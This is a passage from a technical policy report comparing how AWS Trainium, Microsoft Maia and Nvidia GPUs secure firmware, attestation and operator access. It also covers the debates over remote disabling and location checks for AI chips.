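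- Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service, and employees cannot install code directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven. They found no emergency procedure for bypassing the controls and no second route into the hosts. An operator needs a short-lived token that works only on particular resources, and quotas limit how many machines the operator can affect in a given period. The consultants compared the potential damage from a malicious operator to that from a small hardware failure.

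The review excluded the hypervisor, the cards, the cards' firmware and software, and physical security. The consultants did not test the system or examine its code in depth. They said they could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system followed the design. They also gave no assurance about later changes in technology or policy, whether voluntary or forced on AWS.

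None of the seven claims mentions accelerators. The claims about hosts would apply to a host with Trainium attached, but the review did not examine the hypervisor, which connects the two.

Liguori announced the result for AWS in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, which accurately quotes NCC Group's finding of no gaps "as a matter of design". AWS's later summaries are less precise. Wilson lists the review among the "independent validation of our claims" without saying that it involved no testing. The review is good evidence that AWS designed Nitro to keep its own staff out, but weak evidence that any particular server does so.

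### What attestation proves to a customer

In September 2025 AWS launched instance attestation, which it offers for some instances with AI chips. Customers could already set up an instance so that their own administrators had no access to it, but AWS (2025) acknowledged that customers could not verify this from outside.

The system uses NitroTPM, a virtual TPM that Nitro provides to the customer's virtual machine. Suppose a model's developer wants a hospital to run the model on Trainium without being able to copy its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes steps that would make this possible:

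1. The two parties agree on a machine image, the file from which the hospital's instance starts. The image gives the hospital's staff no way to log in.
2. They calculate the measurements that this image should produce.
3. The developer encrypts the weights and tells AWS's key management service to decrypt the weights' key only for an instance with those measurements.
4. The hospital starts the instance. Its software requests an attestation document and includes a public key of its own.
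5. The key management service checks the document. If the measurements match, it encrypts its answer with the instance's public key.

Here the developer and the hospital share some control. The hospital decides when to run the model, but it cannot replace the software without losing access to the weights. Both still depend on AWS, which supplies the hardware, the hypervisor and, in this example, the verifier. The developer could replace AWS as the verifier by checking the document itself.

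The document reports the contents of a set of registers. The most important ones appear below, as described in AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*.

| Register | What it covers | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Early boot code that AWS controls | Nothing about changes, because the values are always the same |
| 4 | The program that starts the operating system | Whether the approved image started |
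| 7 | The rules for accepting signed boot programs | Whether the instance accepts only the customer's certificate |
| 12 | The options given to the boot program | Whether somebody altered those options |

Register 4 can cover the whole image because the boot program contains hashes that stop it from loading anything else. Checking register 7 instead is more convenient because its value stays the same when the customer signs a new version. But an old image with a known flaw would also pass, unless the customer changed the certificate. Caliptra's firmware signatures have the same weakness.

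AWS's tool for calculating the expected measurements mistakenly left out register 12 until version 1.1.0, according to a security advisory that Miggo reproduces. A customer who copied the tool's output into a policy might therefore have accepted an instance with altered boot options.

Registers 0 and 1 stay constant so that AWS can update its early boot code without breaking customers' policies. As a result, customers cannot use the attestation document to check whether AWS has changed that code. The hypervisor signs the document, but none of the listed registers records the hypervisor's own version. If AWS installed the harmful hypervisor from the earlier example, the attestation could look unchanged.

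AWS assigns no register to Trainium's firmware either. Registers 2 and 3 cover "extended or pluggable" firmware, which on an ordinary computer usually means start-up code from add-in cards, and AWS does not say that they include accelerator firmware. Customers can therefore treat Nitro attestation as evidence about the software in the virtual machine, but must rely on AWS's assurances for everything beneath it.

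The security firm Trail of Bits reached a similar view of Nitro Enclaves, an older Nitro feature that creates small isolated virtual machines. Its *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) says users have to assume that the hypervisor "behaves correctly and not maliciously".

AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed instances with Trainium2 in April 2026, but none with the original Trainium or Trainium3, so some Trainium customers may not have had even NitroTPM. By contrast, a chip with Caliptra can sign a report that identifies its own firmware, whatever the host is running.

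### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Since customers have to trust the hypervisor, AWS has tried to prove mathematically that one part of it, the Nitro Isolation Engine, works. The engine is a small program that controls access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to send requests to the engine and cannot reach customers' data directly.

Testing checks a program on particular inputs, while a formal proof covers every input and every state in a mathematical model of the program. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs written for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of the reasoning. By 2026, AWS put the total at 330,000 lines.

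The proofs cover several properties:

- **Functional correctness.** Each operation does what its specification says.
- **Memory safety and no runtime errors.** The engine never reads or writes outside the memory it should use, and never crashes because of an error in its own code.
- **Integrity.** An operation on one virtual machine does not change the private state of another.
- **Confidentiality.** A virtual machine's private data does not reach anyone without permission.

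Confidentiality is the hardest of these to define. Suppose that *s* and *t* are two possible states of a server that look identical to virtual machine B, although virtual machine A holds different secrets in each. Leaving aside information that A is allowed to release, the property says that they must still look identical to B after any operation:

if *s* ≈ *t*, then step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*)

For example, A's memory might contain 42 in *s* and 99 in *t*. If the engine gave a page of that memory to B without erasing it, B would see 42 in one case and 99 in the other. The two states would no longer look identical to B, so the proof would fail. To find this bug with tests, an engineer would have to think of the right sequence of operations.

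Like any proof of this kind, this one depends on assumptions. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that it assumes the hardware is correct, as well as the compiler, which translates the engine's source code into processor instructions. The proof also relies on a specification of Amazon's Graviton5 processor, according to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article about the proof software. If the real processor behaved differently from its specification, the engine could leak data even though the proof was valid.

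The proof covers only part of the engine inside Nitro, although AWS describes Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Saidi says that the proof applies to the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and that AWS intends to extend it to the engine's other major components.

The engine is available on instances that use Graviton5. Saidi does not mention Trainium, and a Trainium machine could use the current version only if its host had a Graviton5 processor. Even then, the proof would cover the isolation of virtual machines on the host, but not what Trainium's firmware does with data received from the host.

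AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, so outside experts could check the proofs without relying on AWS. They would also need evidence that a given server runs the verified engine, but the current attestation document has no register that provides it.

### Trainium in customers' own buildings

AWS also installs Trainium2 and Trainium3 in customers' data centres through a product called AI Factories. The customer supplies the building and power, and AWS installs and runs the machines. The customers AWS quotes include Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company.

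These machines use Nitro, and AWS makes the same promise about operator access as it does for its own data centres. AWS says that only its personnel may operate the infrastructure. A customer can ask for extra conditions, such as audits, monitoring of data access, or staff with a particular nationality or security clearance, and can keep some encryption keys outside AWS.

An AI Factory divides the power to stop a workload between AWS and the customer, but it does not use cryptography to do so. AWS could presumably shut down instances through its administrative interfaces, and the customer could cut the electricity. AWS would still need access to the building to repair the machines. Customers could not install their own firmware, so a government that used an AI Factory could physically stop Trainium from running but would have no say in which firmware it runs.

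The people best placed to tamper with AI Factory hardware may work for the customer, as with TPUs at another company's site, and NCC Group's review did not consider physical attackers. For Outposts, an older product that puts AWS servers on customers' premises, AWS adds a Nitro Security Key to protect the encrypted drive that holds the firmware. Outposts do not support NitroTPM. AWS does not say in its AI Factories FAQ whether they have the key or support NitroTPM.

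Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon intends to go further and sell Trainium3 outside AWS in 2027. Nitro's protections come mostly from the cards and software around the accelerator. If Amazon sold the chips for use in servers without Nitro, buyers would need to know what security features Trainium itself has, and whether they or Amazon would sign its firmware.

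## What protects Microsoft's Maia accelerators?

Microsoft has published very little about the security of Maia, though it has described the security of its Azure servers in some detail. It announced Maia 100 in November 2023 and Maia 200 in January 2026, but does not appear to have said publicly which root of trust either chip uses, who signs the firmware, or whether a customer can get an attestation.

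Russinovich, in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, marked Maia 100 as "Internal" on a list that also included Nvidia and AMD accelerators available to customers. Maia 200 has a wider role. It runs models for Microsoft Foundry, a service for building AI applications, and for the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, according to Microsoft's *Maia 200*. A company that uses these services may never learn which kind of chip handled its request. Microsoft is the vendor, owner and operator of the machines.

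### The security parts of an Azure server

Kelly's August 2025 presentation and Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* cover the same parts of Azure's hardware security. One is Caliptra, which is meant to identify individual chips and record what they booted. The table shows three others and Cerberus, an older Microsoft root of trust.

| Part | At start-up | Device identity | Against a privileged operator |
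|---|---|---|---|
| Cerberus | Provides measurements of the host, BMC and peripherals | Has a unique identity certified by Microsoft | Helps reveal altered firmware and swapped boards |
| Hydra, a secure BMC | Checks and measures the BMC's firmware | Has a built-in root of trust | Protects the management connections to other chips |
| Azure Boost | Admits a server to Azure only in an approved configuration | No separate role described | Keeps management software off the processors that run customers' work |
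| Azure Integrated HSM | Uses measured boot | Can attest its own hardware and firmware | Uses keys without revealing them |

Cerberus's certificate chain leads back to a Microsoft certificate authority, according to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*. Microsoft also checks the identities of server parts to detect an unauthorised change of motherboard. It can then tag the server for eviction and investigation.

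Hydra protects the BMC, which would be especially useful to an attacker. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* explains that a BMC has privileged connections for collecting debug data from processors. Someone who controlled the BMC might use those connections to get around protections elsewhere in the server.

What happens to a server with one altered byte depends on where the byte is:

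- **In the BMC's firmware.** Hydra's root of trust should detect the change when it authenticates the firmware.
- **In the host's start-up software.** Every machine that joins the Azure fleet to run customers' work leaves the factory with secure boot switched on, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*. The host should refuse to load the altered software. If it started anyway, its measurements should be wrong and Azure Boost should keep it out of service.
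- **In the accelerator's firmware.** The result depends mainly on the accelerator's own root of trust, which Microsoft has not described for Maia. Cerberus can cover peripherals, but Microsoft does not name Maia among them.

### Azure Boost and Microsoft's own staff

Azure Boost moves Azure's management software from the host processor to a separate controller, much as Nitro does at AWS. If a customer's program broke out of its virtual machine, it would still be on a different processor from the software that manages the server.

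Boost also lets Microsoft exclude a machine without changing its firmware, because only servers with a verified configuration can connect to Azure. Google's machine credentials have a similar effect. In both cases, the cloud company decides which configurations are acceptable.

AWS says its staff cannot log in to a Nitro host. Microsoft made no such promise in its 2025 description of Boost, and someone at Microsoft must be able to update the Boost controller. Microsoft relies on confidential computing to protect customers from the people and software that run the host. Kelly's list of Azure's confidential computing products included AMD and Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 accelerator, but not Maia.

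### Keys that stay inside a chip

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request. Cloud companies usually keep HSMs in central clusters. A server then has to either send each request across the network or keep a copy of the key in its own memory, where an attacker might steal it.

Microsoft designed the Azure Integrated HSM to avoid both problems, and put one in every new Azure server starting in 2025. If a bank uses a key to sign payments, for example, its software sends each payment to the HSM in the same server and gets back a signature, but never has access to the key. An attacker who took over the bank's software might be able to get false payments signed during the break-in, but could not copy the key and continue elsewhere.

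The chip's design follows Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, which requires strong tamper resistance and automatic erasure of keys, among other things. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* announced that the HSM's firmware was being released as open source, along with an outside audit report. Microsoft says that customers and regulators can use attestation to confirm that the hardware and firmware are approved, making trust "verifiable rather than contractual".

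That claim is about the HSM, which can protect only part of an AI system. A developer could encrypt a model's weights with a key that never leaves the HSM, but an accelerator needs the decrypted weights to run the model. Once the weights are in a Maia 200's 216 gigabytes of attached memory, their safety depends on the accelerator and the software that controls it.

### Who checks the reports?

Microsoft makes the first check itself, verifying the state of each Azure host before it can run customers' workloads. Thousands of hosts restart or undergo repairs every day, and the check is meant to catch malicious or accidental changes made in the supply chain or during maintenance.

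Azure Attestation is a Microsoft service that other software can use as a verifier. It checks evidence from a machine against a policy and issues a signed token if the evidence passes. A key-management service might then release a decryption key to any machine with a valid token.

At Hot Chips in 2023, Caliptra's founders showed Azure Attestation in a diagram with a processor, a BMC, an accelerator and a network card. They wanted these devices to report their measurements consistently, and noted that tenants can see the measurements of confidential devices. They did not set out the protocol, but a combined check would have to verify each device's attestation and confirm that they all belong to the same server.

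Without that confirmation, a server with a compromised accelerator could pass the verifier's random number to a clean accelerator in the next rack and return that chip's report as its own. All the signatures would be valid. The verifier could prevent this with an inventory of the devices in each server, or the host could authenticate the accelerator over a protected connection and include its identity in the host's own report. The TDISP standard supports such connections between a device and a confidential virtual machine. The Integrated HSM supports TDISP, but Microsoft has not said whether Maia does.

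A device without a root of trust cannot sign a report. The verifier would have to rely on the host's description of the device, which a compromised host could falsify.

Microsoft runs Azure Attestation, so if this service checked Maia, Microsoft would be verifying a chip that it also designed, owns and operates. An outside verifier could check the chip instead if Microsoft gave it the original signed reports, the certificates and a list of approved measurements.

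Microsoft's existing Code Transparency Services could help with the last of these. They keep a ledger of firmware and other code in which nobody can alter past entries. The ledger is designed for Microsoft's own products as well as its suppliers', so it could include Maia's firmware, but Microsoft has not said that it does.

### What Microsoft has published about Maia

The next table separates statements about Azure servers in general from statements about the accelerators.

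| Subject | Azure servers in general | Maia 100 | Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Several, including Cerberus and Hydra | An unexplained "Security Management" block | Not described |
| Firmware signing | Secure boot on the host | Not described | Not described |
| Attestation | Microsoft verifies each host | Not described | Not described |
| Encryption between accelerators | No general statement | Supported | Not described |
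| Management | Azure Boost and the BMC | An unexplained "Chip Management" block | Azure's control plane and a separate on-chip channel |

*Inside Maia 100* (Xu and Ramakrishnan, 2024) includes a diagram of the chip with two management blocks, one of them labeled "Security Management". That block might contain a root of trust, but the label alone does not show that it checks firmware or signs attestations.

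Maia 100's clearest security feature is its ability to encrypt network traffic to other accelerators with AES-GCM, which also detects changes to the data in transit. This would protect against someone who tapped a cable or took over a network switch. Xu and Ramakrishnan wrote in an accompanying post that the encryption makes Maia 100 ideal for confidential computing. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft MAIA 100 AI Accelerator for Azure* (2024), a live report on their talk, listed confidential computing among the chip's capabilities. However, a confidential computing service would also need to keep the host's software out of the accelerator's memory and let the customer check the chip before sending it data. Microsoft has not described either feature for Maia 100.

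Microsoft's launch announcement for Maia 200 has one sentence on security. It says that integration with Azure's control plane, the software that manages the cloud, provides "security, telemetry, diagnostics and management capabilities" for chips and racks. It does not describe the security measures.

*Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes how Azure manages the chips. Azure's control plane distributes Maia's firmware across the fleet, checks for faults, and schedules and monitors workloads with the same tools that Azure uses for other accelerators. Inside the chip, control messages travel separately from the model's data, so Azure can still reach a chip that is busy or needs recovery.

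Microsoft can therefore update Maia 200's firmware and decide which workloads it runs. Dighe and Levin described firmware updates as "impactless", so a customer would probably not notice one. The separate management channel is a reliability feature, and we can't infer from its existence what an operator can do through it. It might accept only a few safe commands, as AWS's administrative interfaces do, or it might let an engineer read the chip's memory.

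Maia 200 also has its own network controller. Up to 6,144 accelerators can exchange data through direct links and Ethernet switches without an external network card. This traffic probably bypasses Azure Boost, which handles networking for the host, so any encryption would have to come from Maia. Dighe and Levin described the new network protocol at length without mentioning encryption. Microsoft may have carried encryption over from Maia 100, but it has not said so.

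Later presentations do not appear to fill these gaps. In *Join Microsoft as we share more on Maia 200*, Whalen (2026) promised details of the chip's architecture and implementation at a conference that February. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers another talk slide by slide, including memory, networking and performance, but contains nothing on security.

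### What the host processor might add

Neither Microsoft's launch announcement nor the post by Dighe and Levin names the processor that hosts Maia 200. It may be Cobalt 200, Microsoft's own server processor, about whose security Microsoft has disclosed much more. Bilgin and Stemen (2025) reported in *Announcing Cobalt 200* that the processor encrypts its memory by default and can isolate a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. Cobalt 200 servers also include Azure Boost and an Integrated HSM.

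If Cobalt 200 is the host, Maia 200 servers may have some of these protections too. But Bilgin and Stemen were describing general-purpose servers, not Maia blades. Cobalt's memory encryption would cover the host's memory, and Maia may or may not encrypt its own.

SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Infrastructure* reported in 2023 that every server Microsoft installs has a root of trust that Microsoft developed. Even if that includes Maia servers, the root of trust could be on the circuit board and protect only the host and BMC, not the accelerator.

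### Does Maia contain Caliptra?

The Caliptra specification lists Microsoft's cloud chips among those due to include it, but does not name Maia.

Maia 100 probably does not contain Caliptra, because Microsoft announced the chip four months before version 1.0 of the Caliptra specification came out, and a chip's design has to be finished well before its announcement. Microsoft could have used an early version, but that would have meant building an unfinished specification into an expensive chip. Maia 200 arrived almost two years after version 1.0, so it could contain Caliptra.

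Even if it does, Microsoft could provide both required signatures itself, and outsiders could check the chip only if Microsoft let them see its attestations.

### What an outsider would need to know

To judge who controls a Maia accelerator, an outsider would need answers to these questions:

- Does the chip have its own root of trust, and what is its design? If it is Caliptra, does it only record the chip's other firmware or also decide whether that firmware may run?
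- Who holds the keys that sign Maia's firmware, and could the chip require a second organisation's signature?
- Does the chip reject old firmware with known flaws?
- Who certifies the chip's identity, what does its attestation cover, and can anyone outside Microsoft obtain it?
- Does Maia encrypt its memory and its links to other accelerators, and who controls those keys?
- Which commands does the management channel accept, and can any of them read memory or open a debug port?
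- Has an independent reviewer examined the boot ROM and firmware?

Microsoft could answer several of these questions by publishing a sample attestation from a Maia 200, with its certificate chain and the expected measurements. The management channel would need a separate review, because an attestation shows which firmware started but not what Microsoft's staff can tell it to do.

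## How does Nvidia's own root of trust differ?

Nvidia sells its GPU accelerators to cloud companies and other buyers, so the vendor and the owner are usually different companies. A tenant can get a signed report from the GPU itself. AWS and Microsoft have not described a similar feature for Trainium or Maia. But only Nvidia signs the GPU's firmware, certifies the GPU's identity and publishes the measurements a verifier should expect.

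Nvidia's confidential computing grew out of its protection for films. Older GPUs could keep a decrypted film in an area of memory that most of the chip could not copy data out of, and Nvidia's engineers adapted this idea to protect customers' data. The H100, from the Hopper generation, became Nvidia's first GPU with full confidential computing in 2023, and the newer Blackwell generation also supports it.

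### Keys and processors inside the GPU

Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. No software, firmware or host system ever has access to this key, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

The H100 also has three small processors that matter for security. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together their roles from patents, talks, driver code and experiments. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) sets up and manages the rest of the GPU. SEC2 checks and decrypts incoming commands and data, and erases memory that a customer has finished with.

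All three use RISC-V, an open set of basic processor instructions that any company may build on, but Nvidia's processor designs and firmware are not open.

A Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts as follows, according to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, and Gu and colleagues:

1. The GPU receives power, and the FSP starts from its boot ROM. On some boards, a separate root-of-trust chip also checks the FSP's firmware.
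2. Nvidia's driver, which runs on the host processor, tells the FSP where to find the first GSP firmware. It also sends a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts this firmware.
4. The first GSP firmware checks and loads the main GSP firmware.
5. The GSP checks and starts SEC2.

If an attacker changed one byte of the main GSP firmware, step 4 would fail. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia and that its hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

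The public key in step 2 arrives with the firmware, as it does in Caliptra, so the GPU must hold something fixed to check that key against. Gu and colleagues suspect that the check on SEC2 uses a public key stored in the hardware, but they could not confirm this.

The signature in step 2 uses RSA with a 3,072-bit key, which a large enough quantum computer could break. The Linux kernel documentation lists no post-quantum signature alongside it, whereas Caliptra 2.1 requires both a classical and a post-quantum signature.

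### One attestation, from GPU to verifier

Suppose a start-up rents an H100 and wants to hide its model's weights from the cloud company's staff. It works in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor, and its verifier is a program inside that virtual machine. Gu and colleagues describe the check in detail:

1. Nvidia's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on encryption keys with the GPU. The host can no longer read the messages between them.
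2. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies one for its attestation key and one for its device identity. The driver supplies three more, which link the device to Nvidia's root certificate.
3. The verifier swaps the root certificate for its own copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver. It checks the signatures and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
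4. The GPU sends a signed report. It contains 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
5. The verifier downloads two lists of expected measurements from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the firmware stored on the GPU's board. It checks the signatures on the lists and compares the measurements.
6. If everything matches, the start-up can mark the GPU as ready and release the key that decrypts the weights.

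The GPU derives its attestation key from measurements it takes during startup, including the state of certain security fuses. Caliptra derives its AliasFMC key in a similar way. Nvidia's engineers judged it impractical to measure every register and all the memory, so they selected only the settings that matter most for security.

A GPU might still start if an attacker installed an old, signed firmware release with a known flaw. Nvidia can revoke the certificate for that release's list of measurements, which would make the verifier reject the GPU. Some releases also limit downgrades. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that a Hopper system with firmware 1.8.0 or later does not support downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier.

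Confidential mode also restricts the cloud company's staff. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that the GPU disables JTAG, a common debugging port, and lets the BMC read only basic information about the card's health. Staff can still cut the power. The GPU's memory is not encrypted, and Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to read the data inside.

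In Nvidia's tests of one language model on Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%.

### Many GPUs at once

Large models need several GPUs, so a customer also has to trust the connections between them. On Hopper, a customer who wants confidential computing on more than one GPU has to take all eight in the server, and data crosses between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts those connections.

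Blackwell also introduced the harder problem of verifying switches that tenants share. On the B300, a Blackwell system, several tenants can use separate groups of GPUs while sharing the switches that connect them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a tenant can verify that its GPUs are in confidential mode, but cannot yet get attested evidence of how the host has programmed the switches. The attestation also doesn't cover the software that programs the switches.

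Nvidia says its Vera Rubin platform extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs. The confidential computing conference CC Summit (2026) scheduled a June talk on how to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

### What can a customer check without Nvidia?

The customer can run the verifier alone, but most of what the verifier needs comes from Nvidia.

| What the verifier needs | Who provides it | Can the customer manage without Nvidia? |
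|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | Nvidia, at manufacture | Yes, once the customer has the GPU and a copy of Nvidia's root certificate |
| Current revocation status | Nvidia's online service | No |
| Expected measurements | Nvidia | Only for releases whose signed lists the customer has saved |
| Comparison with the report | The customer's verifier or Nvidia's hosted service | Yes |
| Decision to release secrets | The customer | Yes |

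Nvidia publishes the source code of its local verifier, so customers can inspect it and change its rules. They can also give the verifier a saved list of expected measurements, as Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* explains. But customers could not create a reliable list for a new release without Nvidia, because the firmware is closed.

Customers can instead use the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks the GPU's report on Nvidia's servers and returns a signed result. Nvidia calls this option the most secure in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The service protects against an attacker who has altered the customer's copy of the verifier, but it does not help a customer who wants a check independent of Nvidia.

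Another company's verifier may also depend on Nvidia. Intel Trust Authority can check a processor and a GPU together, but in one arrangement Intel verifies its own processor and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service. Google Cloud's data-pooling service offers Intel as an independent verifier. If it uses this arrangement, Intel would not be verifying the GPU independently.

Revocation gives Nvidia some influence over GPUs it has already sold. If Nvidia revoked the certificates of a cloud company's GPUs, most verifiers would reject those GPUs, and the company might lose tenants who require attestation. The GPUs would still run ordinary work, which needs no attestation. A tenant could also configure its own verifier to ignore the revocation.

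Nvidia also collects the IP addresses of the service's users and the unique identities of their GPUs. An IP address often indicates a rough location, although a user can disguise it.

### Who can sign GPU firmware?

Only Nvidia can. Its descriptions of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs include no firmware signing key for the owner.

The GSP's firmware comes with Nvidia's driver, so a cloud company can choose to keep an old release instead of installing a new one. But it cannot make the GPU itself reject a release the company has not approved. An attacker who took over the host could install a different Nvidia-signed release, and the GPU would also accept firmware signed with a stolen Nvidia key. Under Caliptra's dual signature, an attacker would also need the owner's key to replace Caliptra's own firmware.

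Nvidia controls identity in the same way. Nvidia says the separate root-of-trust chips on its boards do not support attestation certificates from anyone else. Caliptra, by contrast, gives each chip an owner-specific identity.

Some other Nvidia products give their owners more control. BlueField cards handle networking and storage for a server and run their own operating system. Owners can add their own keys to the list that the card uses to approve operating-system software, as Nvidia's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)* describes. These keys apply to software that loads after the firmware that starts the card.

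### What outsiders can inspect

Nvidia publishes the source code of its Linux kernel drivers, which the host uses to communicate with the GPU. The firmware on the GPU and the part of the driver software that launches customers' programs are closed. Even the open driver code includes the first GSP firmware as a compiled binary, which is much harder to study than source code.

As a result, outsiders cannot answer some basic questions about the design. Gu and colleagues found that SEC2 signs attestation reports according to Nvidia's patents, while the FSP signs them according to a company presentation. They could not determine which is right, but noted that this does not affect the customer's side of the process.

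Gu and colleagues also measured how much of the H100 a host can still read in confidential mode. Their program read all 4,194,304 positions in the GPU's main range of control registers. Of these, 99.78% returned zero, which suggests that the GPU hides nearly all register contents from the host. But 1,042 returned other values, and the researchers called on Nvidia to explain what those registers do.

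An H100's owner cannot compile the firmware from source, which a Caliptra chip's owner could do, and can compare the measurements only with Nvidia's list. A match shows that the GPU started with firmware that Nvidia released, but not what that firmware does.

### Nvidia's part in Caliptra

Nvidia also helped found Caliptra, the open alternative, and its engineers wrote the ownership transfer design that CHIPS Alliance is adding to it. Chris Hillier wrote the first draft and James Zhang wrote version 1.0, according to the Open Compute Project's revision history. Zhang's version defines the owner's approval as a second signature on firmware. Nvidia's own GPUs do not appear to give owners such a veto over firmware.

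This may change for some Nvidia hardware. Google's published server management code includes a tool, apparently for Nvidia devices, with settings for both owner keys in that design. This suggests that someone plans to use owner keys with Nvidia devices, but does not show that any GPU accepts them.

Nvidia does not appear to have announced a product that contains Caliptra. The July 2025 Caliptra specification lists commitments from the other three founders, but none from Nvidia. The FSP is the internal root of trust in Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia could still use Caliptra in a later GPU or in another kind of chip.

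| | Caliptra 2.1 | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Design and firmware of the root of trust | Public | Closed |
| Who signs its firmware | Vendor and owner | Nvidia |
| Identity specific to the owner | Yes | None described |
| Accelerators known to use it | None confirmed | All Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs |

The comparison is limited because tenants can already attest Nvidia's GPUs, but nobody has publicly shown an attestation from an accelerator that contains Caliptra (last row).

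### The dispute over remote disabling

Nvidia says that its GPUs have no remote off switch and should never have one. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned the company about possible back doors in the H20, a GPU for the Chinese market. Days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*

Reber argued that a switch built into the hardware would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. Reber compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project that gave the authorities a way to decrypt private calls. Researchers found flaws in that chip, and the project failed. Reber did not object to software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use it.

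Supporters of hardware controls have proposed licensing rather than a secret switch. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. They present licensing as an option for governments if the risks from AI come to justify it, and accept that it would need strong protection against tampering and safeguards for owners' privacy.

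*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on technical options for such controls, addresses the fear of back doors more directly. Its design goals rule out hidden surveillance or control, and it proposes an open design that outsiders can audit. Several parties would have to approve changes to the design's rules.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a quicker option, in which modified firmware stops an existing accelerator unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews the chip's permission to run. On an Nvidia GPU, only Nvidia could sign that firmware. So even if Nvidia's GPUs have no off switch today, the company might be able to add one in an update. An owner could refuse the update, but might not recognise that it contains an off switch, because the firmware is closed.

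Reber's objection is strongest against a secret switch or one that a single organisation controls. Nvidia's signing key already creates a similar danger, since a thief with the key could sign malicious firmware that the GPUs would accept, though the thief would still need a way to install it. Licensing adds a different risk, because if the licence issuer failed or a hostile government took it over, GPUs could stop working without anyone gaining access to the machines.

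### The dispute over location checks

Location checks are meant to reveal smuggling, and they do not have to give anyone the power to stop a chip. Nvidia has been more willing to support them, as long as customers can choose whether to use them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that could estimate a GPU's location, partly from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

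Nvidia's attestation identifies a GPU but does not show where it is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Timing can provide some of the missing evidence. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and it has to go there and back:

maximum distance in km ≈ 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

Suppose an owner says a GPU is in Singapore. If a server there sends the GPU a fresh random number and receives a signed reply 4 milliseconds later, the GPU is at most 400 kilometres away. A GPU in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed up the signal, so a quick reply is good evidence that the GPU is nearby. A slow reply might only mean that the network is busy. The test would fail if somebody copied the GPU's private key and answered from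 another computer in Singapore.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips under export controls. It would not require a remote off switch, though it would have officials study further security features. The bill did not pass in 2025 and does not appear to have become law since.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location checks could benefit chip sellers. If the US government worried about smuggling through a third country, it might restrict all sales there unless it had evidence that chips stayed where they were supposed to be. But they also discuss using location checks to deactivate chips that turn up in restricted countries. That would be a form of remote disabling, so Reber's objections would apply to it too.

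## What have audits found in open and closed roots of trust?

Outsiders know much more about the flaws in Caliptra than about those in the closed roots of trust from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, partly because anyone can search Caliptra's code. A longer list of known flaws therefore does not mean that its design is weaker.

### The 2023 audit of Caliptra 0.9

Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra 0.9 in August 2023, seven months before version 1.0 of the specification came out. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the boot ROM, the first firmware and the runtime firmware. They consulted the circuit design when they needed to, but it was not formally in scope. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists the aims Microsoft chose, which included making sure that nobody could bypass the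 firmware checks or silently drop a measurement.

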